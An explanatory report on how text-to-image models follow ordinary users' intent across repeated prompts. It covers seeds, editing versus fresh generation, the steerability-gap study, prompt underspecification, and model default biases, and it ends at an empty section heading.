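# How well text-to-image models follow ordinary users' intent over repeated prompts

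## How a person and an image model work together

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. These models reached the general public in 2022, and people now use them to make party invitations, school posters, shop signs and jokes. Many are non-expert users, who have no training in writing prompts or in how the models work. They type a prompt, look at the picture, and then change the prompt or ask for an edit, as many times as they are willing to. This process is called iterative prompting, and each request together with the resulting image is a turn. A user's intent is whatever they want the image to show or achieve, including wishes they have not yet put into words. This report is about how well the images follow that intent over repeated turns.

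### One session

Suppose the secretary of a hiking club needs an icon for the club's app. The club walks mostly in flat woodland, its colour is dark green, and the icon has to be readable at the size of a fingernail. The secretary types "app icon for a hiking club" and gets a glossy orange picture of a snowy peak at sunset, in a rounded frame, with a row of tiny letters along the bottom. The picture looks good but doesn't suit the club, so the secretary types "simpler, and green". The second picture is simpler and green, but a pine tree has replaced the peak, and the rounded frame, which the secretary liked, is gone.

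The secretary's intent could have been lost at several points. Part of it did not exist yet, since hardly anyone thinks "no sunset" before seeing the sunset. The secretary did have the woodland and the dark green in mind, but left them out of the prompt. The software may then have reworded the prompt, and the image model had to fill in everything that six words leave open. Next, the secretary had to work out what was wrong with the result and describe it, and "simpler" had to cover the lettering, the gloss and the sunset without naming any of them. The system that received this second request may not have had the first picture to work from.

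The secretary can't tell from the result alone which of these steps failed, and the remedies differ. A longer description would have brought in the woodland, but it does little if the system discards the frame on every turn. A non-expert would also be unlikely to know to write a prompt as detailed as the sample logo prompt in OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*. That prompt, for a bakery named Field & Flour, runs to more than seventy words and covers the silhouette, padding, gradients and legibility at small sizes.

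### From words to a picture

Image models work with numbers, so a neural network called a text encoder first converts the prompt into numbers. It splits the prompt into short pieces, called tokens, and computes a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. Each token's vector depends on the tokens around it, so "boot" has a different vector in "hiking boot" than in "car boot". In the basic design, the image model receives no other information about the prompt.

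The image model, in that same design, is a diffusion model. To train one, engineers take pictures with captions and spoil the pictures with random noise, in amounts that run from slight to total:

noisy picture = a × clean picture + b × noise

Here a falls from 1 towards 0 as b rises from 0 towards 1. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption's vectors, and estimates the noise. Training adjusts the network until its estimates are good.

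To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise. It has the network estimate how to clean it, removes part of the noise, and repeats this, often for a few dozen steps. The network uses the prompt's vectors at every step, and a setting called guidance strength controls how strongly they influence the picture. The early steps set the broad layout, and the later ones add edges and texture. Many systems do all of this on a compressed version of the picture and decompress it at the end.

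The network has learned which kinds of pictures go with which captions, and snowy peaks presumably often go with "hiking". The training data and the noise determine whatever the prompt leaves open, and no step in this procedure compares the picture with what the secretary wants.

### Seeds, or why one prompt gives many pictures

A random number generator produces the starting noise from a number called the seed. Systems usually pick a new seed every time, which is why Firefly, Adobe's image generator, returns different pictures even when everything else stays the same, according to Adobe's *Understanding Firefly API Seeds*. Midjourney, another image generator, lets users fix the seed at any whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295, according to its help page *Seeds*. The same six words from the secretary therefore have more than four billion possible starting points on Midjourney.

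Reusing a seed should reproduce the same picture. Runware, which sells access to image models, promises identical output for the same seed and settings in its documentation page *Seed*. Google Cloud's *Generate deterministic images* promises the same for Google's Imagen model, but only if the developer turns off the digital watermark. Midjourney is more cautious: it describes seeds as 99% identical in version 8.1, warns that they may stop working as expected after a break, and advises against using them to carry a style or character from one prompt to another.

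Changes in the noise make it harder to learn from repeated attempts. When the secretary asked for green and got a pine tree, the prompt had changed and the noise probably had too, so the word "green" may not have caused the tree. Midjourney recommends locking the seed for this reason, as a control in an experiment, but that only helps people who know that seeds exist. OpenAI's table of settings for GPT-Image-2.6 doesn't include a seed.

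The same OpenAI guide has an example of this difficulty. OpenAI ran one prompt, for a paper-cut picture of a football team celebrating a championship, at three levels of "complexity", a setting for how much the model plans before it renders. At the low level, the trophy had a crown on it. At the medium level, it had a laurel wreath. At the high level, the sign with the word "CHAMPIONS" moved from in front of the team into the stands. The higher setting may have improved the composition, but OpenAI shows only one picture per level, and three pictures made at the same level might have differed as much.

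### Three ways to ask again

A plain diffusion system keeps nothing from one prompt to the next. A multimodal chat model takes in text and images together, and its input at each turn can include earlier messages and images from the conversation.

A chat model may draw the picture itself or call a separate image model. OpenAI's *Image generation* describes the second arrangement on the company's developer platform, where a general chat model revises the user's prompt and calls an image model as a tool. Google's *Nano Banana image generation* presents picture-making as a native ability of Gemini, the company's family of chat models. Image models also differ in how they draw. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported in March 2026 that Google and OpenAI had mixed autoregressive components into their image models. An autoregressive model builds its output piece by piece, with each piece depending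 on the ones before it, much as a chat model builds a sentence. Midjourney still relied on diffusion alone, and The Decoder judged it weaker than those rivals on complex prompts.

The drawing method probably matters less to the secretary than how the system handles "simpler, and green", which it can do in three quite different ways.

The system can run a *fresh generation*, using only the new prompt. It then has no record of the peak, the frame or the hiking club, so a simple green chair would be a reasonable result. People who use a system this way have to write out the whole description again at every turn, and each image starts from new noise unless they fix the seed.

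The system can run a *generation informed by the conversation*, which also starts a new picture but includes the earlier messages and images in the model's input. The hiking club carries over because the input still mentions it. The rounded frame is more likely to change, since the model redraws the whole icon.

The software can also run an *edit*, which starts from the existing picture. With Qwen-Image-Edit, an editing model from the Chinese Qwen team, the software feeds the picture in twice, according to NVIDIA, which hosts the model: once through a model that handles images and language, to control what the picture means, and once through an encoder that captures how it looks. This ties the new image closely to the old one, but details the user didn't ask to change may still change, and over successive edits these small changes can add up to what researchers call drift. OpenAI advises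 developers who need part of an image to stay identical to the pixel to paste the approved edit into the original themselves.

People often can't see whether the model is making a new image or editing the last one. On OpenAI's developer platform, an app's developer controls this with a setting that can be "generate", "edit" or "auto", and "auto" lets the chat model choose. The prompt "try again, simpler" might well come from a secretary who liked the frame and wants an edit, or from one who hated the whole image and wants a new one.

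### The systems people use in late 2026

People use ChatGPT to make images on a mass scale. When OpenAI launched its current image system on November 4, it reported 4 billion images a week (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026), up from the roughly 3 billion it had reported in September. The count includes images that other companies' software requests through OpenAI's developer platform, so it overstates how many images people make by typing into a chat window.

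OpenAI's system can create an image from scratch, create one using the conversation as context, or edit an existing image. Its September release, described in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), also let ChatGPT users place comments directly on a picture and draw a rough sketch for the model to work from. OpenAI said that earlier changes were now more likely to survive later ones, and that long series of edits no longer reduced image quality. The announcement supports this with sample videos and gives no failure rates. The prompting guide for the newer 2.6 models still tells users to change one thing at a time, repeat the details they want to keep, and inspect the result.

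Google's Gemini app runs on Nano Banana 2, a model for generating and editing images that Fortin and Alessio (2026) introduced in February in *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model*. In the app, a user clicks "Create image" and types a prompt. People under 18 can't edit images there, according to Google's help page, *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps*, a restriction that teachers and parents may run into. Since Gemini works conversationally and accepts both text and images, it too supports all three kinds of repeated use. Google built the cheaper Nano Banana 2 Lite for speed and cost, and states that it has not optimised that model for edits over several turns. Someone using another company's app may not know which of these models it uses.

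Midjourney has added conversation to a style of prompting that traditionally describes a scene and gives no instructions. That style suits generating new images. With version 8.1, one prompt in the quick draft mode returns 24 small pictures, so a user can compare many candidates before writing a second prompt. Midjourney's *Draft & Conversational Modes* describes another option, in which the user talks or types in ordinary language, for example to ask for a variation of image 4, and an AI writes the prompts.

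Midjourney added editing by instruction to its current generation of models in August 2026, as announced in its *Edit Model for V8*. According to its *Edit Model*, users can give instructions for a whole picture, supply up to four reference images, or mark an area to change. Since September 24, edits to a marked area alter only the pixels inside it, according to a company announcement collected in Releasebot's *Midjourney Release Notes*. This is a firmer promise than OpenAI makes about edits by instruction in its guide, but it requires the user to mark the area.

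In October Midjourney began testing a "Thinking Mode", in which the system checks its picture against the prompt for errors such as wrong objects or garbled text, then generates again. This could catch plain errors, but it would not have helped the secretary much, because a snowy peak at sunset matches "app icon for a hiking club" well, and the problem was what the prompt left out.

### Measuring how alike two images are

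Researchers use image similarity scores, which measure how close one picture is to another, to check whether a series of turns is making progress. Comparing pictures pixel by pixel works badly because shifting an icon slightly to the left changes many pixels, even though a person would call it the same icon. Commonly used scores therefore compare vectors that neural networks compute from the pictures.

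CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an encoder for images and an encoder for text. OpenAI trained the two on 400 million pictures with captions, so that a picture and its own caption end up with similar vectors. CLIP similarity between two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. Because training relied on captions, the score reflects what captions usually mention, such as a boot, a mountain or a cartoon style. It is much less reliable on the number of trees, which side the boot is on, or which of two objects is green. Two icons can therefore get a high similarity score even if they differ in most of what the secretary cares about.

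DreamSim, a measure from 2023, is closer to how people judge visual similarity. Its developers showed people a reference picture with two variants and asked which variant looked more like the reference. They collected about 20,000 of these triplets and tuned a combination of existing image encoders, including CLIP's, to match people's choices. DreamSim produces a distance, so a lower number means the images are more alike, and it responds to layout, pose and colour as well as subject matter.

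Both measures need a target picture. An experimenter can give people a picture to reproduce, but the secretary started with only an idea. Both measures also score the image as a whole, without accounting for which details matter to the user. A wrong letter in the club's name would barely change either score, but it would make the icon unusable for the club.

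## How close people get to the image they want

To measure how close people get to the image they want, a study must first establish what that image is. It must then find out why they missed it. If a hiking club's secretary ends up with the wrong icon, the model may have been unable to make the right one, or it may have been able to make it from a prompt the secretary never tried. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) separates these two failures and measures the second in ten image models.

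### Two gaps

Vafa and colleagues call all the images that a given model is able to generate its producible set. They represent what a user wants by a reward function, a rule that gives every possible image a number for how well it serves that user's purpose. Let B be the number for the best image conceivable, M the number for the best image in the model's producible set, and O the number for the image the user actually obtains. The total shortfall then splits in two:

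B − O = (B − M) + (M − O)

B − M is the producibility gap, which exists when the model can't make the ideal image. M − O is the steerability gap, which exists when the user doesn't reach the best image the model can make.

Suppose the secretary would give the ideal icon 10 points. The best icon the model can produce is worth 9, perhaps because it never gets the club's old emblem quite right. The secretary gives up with an icon worth 5. The producibility gap is 10 − 9 = 1, and the steerability gap is 9 − 5 = 4. Teaching the model to draw the emblem could recover at most one point, while the other four are available from the current model.

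The formula only subtracts M and adds it back, but it shows how a weaker model can serve someone better. Suppose a second generator makes only flat icons in two colours. Its best icon might be worth 7 to the secretary, who quickly reaches one worth 6.5. The gaps are now 3 and 0.5, and the secretary gets a better icon than before, even though this model's best images are less impressive than the first model's. Vafa and colleagues point out that a model that can make only one picture is perfectly steerable, because everyone who uses it gets the best picture it can make. Such a model is close to useless, though, and a model that can make every picture people want might still leave them with arbitrarily bad ones.

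A large steerability gap isn't necessarily the user's fault. The secretary's four missing points could come from details left out of the prompt, words the model ignored, or an unlucky seed, and the formula doesn't separate these causes. The gap also depends on the user, since two people with the same goal could steer differently. Vafa and colleagues note this in a footnote, though they otherwise write as if each goal led to one human response.

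Most tests of image models can't detect this gap. Older quality measures, such as Inception Score and Fréchet Inception Distance, rate a model's images with no user involved. Other benchmarks supply a prompt and grade the image against it. *FLUX-Reason-6M & PRISM-Bench* (2025) graded 19 models on how well their images matched the prompts and how good they looked. The secretary's snowy peak would score well on such a test because it matched the prompt, but that prompt was only a rough first attempt to describe the image the secretary wanted.

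### The copying test

Measuring M − O directly would require the secretary's reward function and the best icon in the producible set, and nobody has either. The secretary couldn't write down the reward function, and the best icon might come from any of countless prompts and billions of seeds.

Vafa and colleagues get round both problems by working backwards. They have a model make a picture, show that picture to a person, and ask the person to make it again with the same model. The goal is now in plain view, and the value of any attempt depends only on how far it is from the goal, as other people judge it:

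value of an image = −(distance from the goal image)

The goal image is at distance 0 from itself, so B is 0. The model has already made that image, so it belongs to the producible set and M is also 0. The producibility gap is therefore 0. If the person ends up with a picture at distance 4, the steerability gap is 0 − (−4) = 4, and the miss can't be explained by the model being unable to produce the goal image.

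*ArtWhisperer* (2023) describes an earlier game of this kind, in which players saw a target image and tried to match it by prompting Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open model. The game produced a dataset of more than 50,000 interactions. A fixed target makes it possible to score progress, but it doesn't by itself separate the two gaps. If a player fails to match a photograph of a particular street, the model may have been unable to draw it. Vafa and colleagues rule this out by using only targets that the model under test generated.

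The study used ten models: DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 from OpenAI, four versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 from Stability AI, two Flux models from Black Forest Labs, Ideogram-v2-turbo, and Photon-flash from Luma Labs. The team made each goal image by giving a model a random caption from PixelProse, a large collection of detailed image descriptions. Participants saw the goal image but not its caption. They wrote a prompt, looked at the result and revised the prompt, with five attempts for each goal. They used only text, and each attempt generated a new image from scratch.

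The team recruited 277 participants through Prolific, a website for paid surveys, so most were probably non-expert users. They worked on 554 goal images, two each on average, and made five attempts at each goal, for a total of 2,770 pictures. Other people on Prolific gave 18,550 ratings. Some of these raters scored how similar each attempt was to the goal on a 10-point scale. They saw all five attempts at one goal in a row, in random order, along with at least one copy of the goal itself, so they knew what a 10 looked like. Others rated how satisfied they would be if they had been trying to generate the goal image and had got this one instead, which is closer to ordinary use.

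### How satisfied the raters were

The raters found the attempts unsatisfactory 60% of the time. They would have been "very unsatisfied" with 27% and "very satisfied" with only 10%.

By subtraction, about 33% of the ratings were "somewhat unsatisfied" and 30% "somewhat satisfied". Almost two thirds were therefore in the two middle categories, and the average on a scale from 1 to 4 is about 2.2. The typical attempt was a near miss or a poor likeness, and complete failures were much less common. The secretary, for example, might get an icon with a boot and some trees, in roughly the right green, but still not the icon they wanted.

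The 60% covers all five attempts, including first tries that a real user would throw away, so it makes the results look somewhat worse than they would for the picture a person finally keeps. The difference may not be large, because judges found the fifth picture closer to the goal than the first only 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The table below gives averages for each model. Vafa and colleagues reverse the DreamSim scale, so a higher number means a closer match. The last two columns show prompt-output misalignment, which is how often judges found that a prompt described the goal image better than it described the image the model made from it.

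| Model | Similarity to goal (DreamSim) | Misalignment, first prompt | Misalignment, fifth prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Flux-dev | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Flux-1.1-pro-ultra | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Ideogram-v2-turbo | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Photon-flash | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| SD3-large | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| SD3.5-medium | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
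| SD3.5-large-turbo | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| SD3.5-large | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Nine of the ten models have similarity scores between 0.62 and 0.70. DALL-E 2, from 2022, scores 0.52, and human raters also ranked it last. The raters ranked Photon-flash first, while Flux-dev ranks first on DreamSim. Larger models did only marginally better than smaller ones from the same family. The differences among the newer models are small, as Vafa and colleagues emphasise, but the oldest model was plainly harder to steer, which is a reason not to treat the 60% as fixed.

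The ranking also needs some care because people using each model, such as DALL-E 2 or Flux, tried to copy pictures made by that same model. A model with a strong style of its own might therefore score too high, since almost anything a user typed would come out in the same style as the goal.

### Descriptions that fit the goal better than the result

A low satisfaction rate could just mean that people describe pictures badly, and the misalignment measure is a check on that. Suppose the goal icon shows a green boot in front of two trees. A participant types "a green boot in front of two trees", and the model returns a brown boot in front of a green hill. A judge who compares the prompt with both pictures will find that the prompt fits the goal better, so it would be unfair to blame the participant's wording.

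Judges chose the goal image 54% of the time on first prompts and 62% of the time on fifth prompts.

The 54% will include some prompts that fitted both pictures equally well, so it isn't the share of prompts that models disobeyed. Judges who have to choose in such cases will split about evenly. If 60% of the cases were ties, they would contribute 30 of the 54 points, and only the other 24 would come from prompts that fitted the goal better.

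Even so, 0.54 is a poor result, because the comparison ought to favour the model's own output. The model made its output from the participant's prompt but made the goal image from a different text. If it followed every word of the prompt, its output would fit the prompt at least as well as the goal image did, and the score should be 0.5 or lower. A careless description would lower the score further, because it would fit the model's output but not the goal image.

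The rise to 0.62 is harder to interpret because each model was tested on about 55 goals, which gives standard errors of around 0.06. DALL-E 3's fall from 0.56 to 0.52 may be chance, though Ideogram's jump from 0.46 to 0.70 looks too big to be noise. The average over ten models should be steadier, so the overall rise is probably real. One plausible explanation is that people added details as they went along, which made their prompts describe the goal better, but that the models did not follow the longer prompts as well.

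Vafa and colleagues conclude that text is an inefficient way to steer models because people struggle to describe everything in an image, and models often don't follow the description even when they can make the picture. Learning to write better descriptions would therefore help with only part of the secretary's problem.

### How much of the gap is down to the seed

Participants didn't know the seed behind the goal image, so even guessing the original caption word for word would almost certainly have produced a different picture. Vafa and colleagues defend this as realistic, since users who want a certain image don't know which seed would produce it either. But it raises the question of how much of the gap between participants' images and the goal comes from the seed rather than the prompt.

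One of two tests that bear on this repeated the experiment with eight of the models and let participants choose seeds as well as prompts. It excluded the two DALL-E models because OpenAI's developer platform doesn't let anyone set their seed. Participants could keep a seed that gave the right general look or try another if it didn't. Seed choice made no detectable difference. Average DreamSim similarity was 0.674 with it and 0.672 without, and on the fifth attempt it was 0.690 with and 0.695 without.

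Giving non-expert users a box for the seed doesn't seem to get them closer to their goal, even though Midjourney advises locking the seed while experimenting with words. Five attempts may be too few for the method to help, or people may not have known how to use the option.

The other test limited the seeds instead of offering a choice of them. The team made three versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo that could use only one, two or three seeds. In the one-seed version, every attempt started from the same noise as the goal image. In the two-seed version, the software picked randomly between the goal's seed and one other for each attempt. People got closer to the goal when the model had fewer seeds. At least some of the steerability gap therefore comes from noise that people can't remove by rewording their prompts.

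Restricting the seeds also made the models less capable. To measure this, the team took 50 target images made by models outside the Stable Diffusion family and looked for the closest match each version could produce. They couldn't search every prompt, so they had a language model write slight variations of each target's original prompt, generated up to 30 pictures per target, and kept the closest one. With fewer seeds, the closest picture was less similar to the target. Cutting the seeds narrows the gap between M and O but lowers M, so the secretary would get fewer surprises but also lose some of the better icons.

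Vafa and colleagues don't think this tradeoff is inevitable outside their artificial setup. They point out that DALL-E 3 is more sophisticated than DALL-E 2 but no harder to steer.

The 60% figure would be much easier to interpret if the original preprint had also reported how satisfied raters would be with a second picture generated from each goal's own caption with a new seed. That rating would roughly equal the score of a participant who worded prompts perfectly. Without it, it isn't clear how many of the unsatisfactory attempts could have succeeded with better prompts.

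### Whether experts do better

Professional artists do only slightly better than laypeople at getting the image they want, which suggests that lack of skill is not the main problem. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) compared the two groups on a purpose-built platform, using the same kind of modern text-to-image model. One task was to copy an image and the other was to make something creative. The artists' copies were slightly more faithful, and their creative pictures were slightly more creative.

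Artists presumably notice more in a picture than non-artists do, and have words for the light, composition and style. This seems to have helped them only a little in the copying task. GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model that can process images, also did both tasks by writing prompts for the image model. It performed on par with the human participants in copying and, on average, beat even the artists in the creative task, though people still produced the best results in both.

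This fits well with the misalignment scores. If part of what people write has no effect on the image, a richer vocabulary will help only to a limited extent, whether it comes from an artist or a chat model. But artists are experts in pictures, not necessarily in prompts. Someone who has used one image model for a year may know which words affect its images and which tend not to, and comparing artists with laypeople can't show how much that knowledge helps.

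Expressing ideas clearly seems to matter more than technical training. In an article from MIT's Sloan business school, the researcher Holtz describes a related study of image prompting with participants of many ages, occupations and levels of education. The best prompters "weren't software engineers", Holtz said, but people who could express ideas clearly in everyday language. An average over all non-expert users therefore hides a good deal of variation among them.

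### The same test with headlines

To test whether the problem is specific to images or applies to steering by text in general, Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller version of the test on five language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They had each model rewrite news headlines in a particular style and tone, and used the results as goals. Participants saw the original headline and the goal, and had five attempts to get the model to turn the first into the second. They could use words from the original, but not words that appeared only in the goal, so that they couldn't dictate the answer.

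In one case, a participant was trying to turn a headline about what James Gandolfini's son had learned the night before into "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The participant began by asking for something like a sceptical scientific article. The first result was very close to the goal, with "Artistic Evolution" and "A Critical Examination" in it. The participant then asked for a more artistic tone, a journal title, less fancy words and finally the artist's full name, adding each request to the end of the previous prompt. The fifth headline named Michael Gandolfini but had lost both "critical" and "evolution". The secretary lost the rounded frame in much the same way.

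Across 118 goal headlines and 62 participants, raters were very satisfied only about 17% of the time. Average satisfaction was 2.54 on the scale from 1 to 4, a little better than the roughly 2.2 for images. In 47% of cases, raters found the last headline closer to the goal than the first, which is no better than chance. By model, this figure ranged from 40% for GPT-4o to 59% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with standard errors of about 6 points.

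So the difficulty isn't unique to image models or to starting noise, although the ban on words makes the headline test rather unnatural. Someone who wants the word "evolution" in a headline can normally just ask for it. The secretary can't ask for an exact icon in the same way, because no set of words amounts to the picture itself. In that respect, the restricted headline task may be a fair imitation of prompting for images.

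### From copying a picture to having an idea

The obvious objection to the experiment is that participants copy a picture already on the screen, whereas ordinary users start with ideas of their own.

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* distinguishes steering tasks, in which the user has a clearly defined goal, from creative tasks, in which the goal is open and people improve their results more by exploring and selecting than by being precise. The copying test is purely a steering task. Someone who just wants a beautiful picture for a birthday card can be delighted with an image that looks nothing like what they first imagined, so a 60% failure rate has little relevance to them.

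The secretary is somewhere in between. The dark green, the woodland and legibility at small sizes are required, but the icon could show a boot, a signpost or a fern. Many icons would do, so the secretary should be able to reach an acceptable one more easily than a participant could reach one particular image.

But copying is also easier than real use, because participants could look at their goal as often as they liked. They didn't have to find out what they disliked or decide what "simpler" should mean. *The Steerability of Generative Models* (Bentley, 2025), a thesis on the same framework and benchmark, describes steering mechanisms as tools that help users "articulate and achieve their goals". The copying test covers achieving a goal and some of articulating it. It leaves out working out what the goal is, which may be the hardest part for many non-expert users. One difference makes copying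 harder than real use and the other makes it easier, and the experiment can't show which effect is larger.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of goals. The framework averages the gap over the things people really want from a model, while the experiment averages it over pictures made from random captions. The true gap could be smaller if people mostly ask for simple subjects or for the kinds of picture that image models make most readily. If they mostly ask for flyers with exact wording or a likeness of their own dog, the true gap also includes the producibility gap, which the experiment sets to zero by design.

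The goal was also strict, because raters judged every attempt next to the target, which draws attention to differences that a user with only a mental image might never notice. The satisfaction question partly offsets this, since raters could say they were satisfied with an imperfect copy, and 40% of the time they did. But the raters hadn't written the prompts, so they had to imagine whether the people who had would be satisfied.

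However, the strictness of the goal can't fully explain the shortfall. The misalignment measure doesn't require a near-exact copy, because a judge only decides which of two pictures a sentence describes better. When Vafa and colleagues kept the same demanding kind of goal but let people choose between suggested images instead of rewriting prompts, improvement from the first picture to the last was more than twice as large. If the goals had been out of reach, this change shouldn't have helped that much.

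A smaller concern is how much effort participants made. The median time for the team's surveys was between 9 and 15 minutes. If the prompting survey was typical, participants spent about a minute to a minute and a half on each of their ten prompts, including looking at the results. Someone making an icon for a club might try harder, or might give up after two pictures.

### Newer systems

All ten image models date from 2024 or earlier, and participants could steer them only by text. Vafa and colleagues answer that text prompting was the most common method across these models, and that their test can accommodate others, such as marking part of an image for the model to redraw. They didn't simply rely on existing tests of image editing because, although those tests measure steering, a model that misses the target may have been incapable of producing it. In the abstract of the version published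 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, they still conclude that the image and language models they tested all perform poorly on steerability.

The change in controls since then is probably more important than the change in picture quality. Participants got one picture per attempt, whereas a Midjourney user can now choose the best of 24 drafts from one prompt. Participants also started from scratch every time, but a ChatGPT or Gemini user can keep a nearly right picture and ask for one correction. This should narrow the gap if the rest of the picture stays the same.

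Newer models may also follow the wording of prompts more closely, which would lower the misalignment scores. *FLUX-Reason-6M & PRISM-Bench* tested 19 models, including GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, both from 2025. It found that the leading commercial models were pulling further ahead of the open ones, though even the best could still improve in some respects. These results show how well models follow a given prompt and can't be converted into a steerability gap.

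No one seems to have published a repeat of the copying test on the image systems that ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney offer in late 2026. A repeat would need at least a new rule against uploading the goal image, because all three systems accept pictures as input. Uploading the image and asking for a copy would defeat the purpose of the test, much as dictating the words would have in the headline test.

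## What a prompt leaves out

A clear prompt can still leave out most of what its writer wants. The hiking club's secretary never mentioned the dark green, and had no opinion about sunsets until one appeared in an image. A longer prompt could have specified the dark green, but not a preference the secretary hadn't yet formed. Words can also be ambiguous, and some qualities, such as the right line thickness, are easy to recognise but hard to describe.

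### Counting the missing details

Researchers call a prompt underspecified when many different images would satisfy it. A small calculation shows how much a short prompt leaves open. Suppose an icon has ten attributes, such as its main object, colour, frame and background, and each can take four equally likely values. The number of possible icons is

4^10 = 1,048,576

This equals 2^20, so picking out one icon takes 20 bits of information. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. A prompt that fixes three attributes supplies 6 bits and leaves the model to choose among 4^7 = 16,384 icons, which takes the other 14 bits. If the model chose at random, it would match the secretary's intended icon on all seven remaining attributes once in 16,384 pictures, on average.

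Real pictures have far more than ten attributes. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) points out that the combinations grow exponentially with the number of attributes, so no realistic set of pictures could cover them all. The list of attributes also changes as the picture takes shape. If the secretary settles on a boot, for example, someone has to decide which way it points. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose new attributes as it learns what a user wants, because a portrait has attributes, such as gaze and facial expression, that a landscape doesn't.

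Assuming that all values are equally likely makes the problem look worse than it is, though, because models favour certain values and users often want the same ones. Suppose the model gives the secretary the desired value 80% of the time on each of the seven open attributes, independently. The chance of getting all seven right is then 0.8^7, or about one in five, so a few tries should be enough.

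If the secretary has unusual wishes on two of the seven, woodland and flat colour, which the model produces only 5% of the time each, the chance that the same short prompt works falls to 0.8^5 × 0.05^2, or about one in 1,200. Mentioning those two wishes would raise the chance to about one in three, if the model followed both instructions. Mentioning the details that differ from the model's usual output therefore matters more than writing many details, but non-expert users have little way of knowing in advance what that output is.

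### What the model fills in

A model fills in what a prompt leaves out with details that were typical in its training pictures. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measured this for 30 everyday objects. It gave four models prompts that named an object in a setting but left out its visual attributes, and then prompts that added one attribute at a time. When the attributes were left out, the models drew passenger planes, wooden tables and perched birds. Some of the models could also draw a military plane, a glass table or a flying bird when the user added that one word to the prompt.

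To find out where the defaults come from, Teotia and colleagues trained a model on a single known set of captioned pictures and compared its output with that set. How strongly an attribute dominated the training pictures correlated with how strongly it dominated the generated ones, at 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. One exception was flying birds, which were fairly common in the training pictures, but the model rarely drew one unless the prompt asked for it.

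*GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) examined 720,000 images from 12 models, found limited variation in all of them, and identified underspecified training captions as a key reason. People who caption a photo of a round cookie presumably just write "cookie" and mention the shape only when it is unusual, such as a star, so a model would learn to associate the word "cookie" with round ones. Users later leave the same obvious details out of their prompts.

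In one example from *GRADE*, 98% of the cookies were round. *GRADE* measures variation as entropy, in bits. Four equally common shapes would give 2 bits, while a split of 98% round and 2% anything else gives about 0.14. A person who wanted a star-shaped cookie but didn't say so would need about 50 pictures, on average, to get even one that wasn't round.

It isn't clear whether variety is improving. Rassin and colleagues found less variation in stronger models. Teotia and colleagues saw a similar but small effect, from 0.815 for their smallest model to 0.785 for their largest, on a scale where 1 means perfectly balanced output. Raising the guidance strength, which increases the prompt's influence on the picture, also reduced variety. But when Albuquerque and colleagues had people compare sets of eight pictures from five models, two of the newer models, Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1, ranked highest.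 The human comparison is probably closer to what users notice, since raters counted the different colours or materials they could see. However, it only ranks models against one another, so even the most varied of the five could still draw nearly all its cookies round.

### When the typical picture is the wrong one

A model's defaults are more likely to bother users when they concern people than when they concern the shape of a cookie. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,831 scenes built around recorded stereotypes, each with a prompt that leaves the relevant attribute open. In one scene, a bride stands beside a groom at an outdoor wedding, and all four models tested drew a white couple, although the prompt didn't mention race. Across the benchmark's prompts, Qwen-Image, an open model from China, drew the stereotype in 52% of its pictures and the opposite in 5%.

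The 52% doesn't apply to ordinary prompts, because Dai and colleagues started with 4,705 scenes and kept only those in which Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype. About a third of the original scenes leaned that way, which is still a lot, but those scenes also came from collections of stereotypes. The selected scenes produced stereotyped pictures on models not used in the selection too. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 averaged 3.5 on a stereotyping scale from 0 to 5, and Nano Banana 2, the model in Google's Gemini app, averaged 3.2 on the requests for which it returned a picture. Stating the attribute in the prompt didn't always help. When asked for a woman working as a mover, Qwen-Image still drew men.

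Defaults can also affect how people in a picture treat one another. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values Are Generated?*, gave six systems 960 everyday scenes that different cultures might picture differently, such as a family setting the rules for its home. In that case all six systems drew parents and children working out the rules together. The team scored the pictures on six pairs of opposing values, including equality against hierarchy and individual freedom against duty to the group. For each pair, with the opposing values called A and B, the score is

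(pictures showing only A − pictures showing only B) / (pictures showing A, B or both)

so it runs from −1 to 1. Five of the six systems leaned the same way on every pair, and the sixth differed on only one. The pictures tended towards equality, individual freedom and enjoyment.

Switching the prompts from English to Chinese barely changed this, moving no average score by more than 0.09. Setting the scene in China rather than the United States had a larger effect, raising hierarchy scores by 0.31 and lowering individualism scores by 0.22 with English prompts, but the systems mostly still leaned in the same direction. When the prompt named no country, the pictures were generally closer to those set in the United States than to those set in China. People who write in Chinese would therefore mostly get the same scene as people who write in English, even if they expected it to show how a Chinese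 family settles the rules.

These scores depend on AI models acting as judges. Lyu and colleagues checked the judges against human reviewers on only 20 images and found about 83% agreement. Their two scoring methods also gave opposite results on how much tolerance for uncertainty the pictures seem to convey. The finding about language is more reliable, because any consistent error by the judges should affect both languages alike. The scores don't show whether a given user minds, since a country's average survey values can't establish what one person there wants in a picture.

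### Ten artists against the defaults

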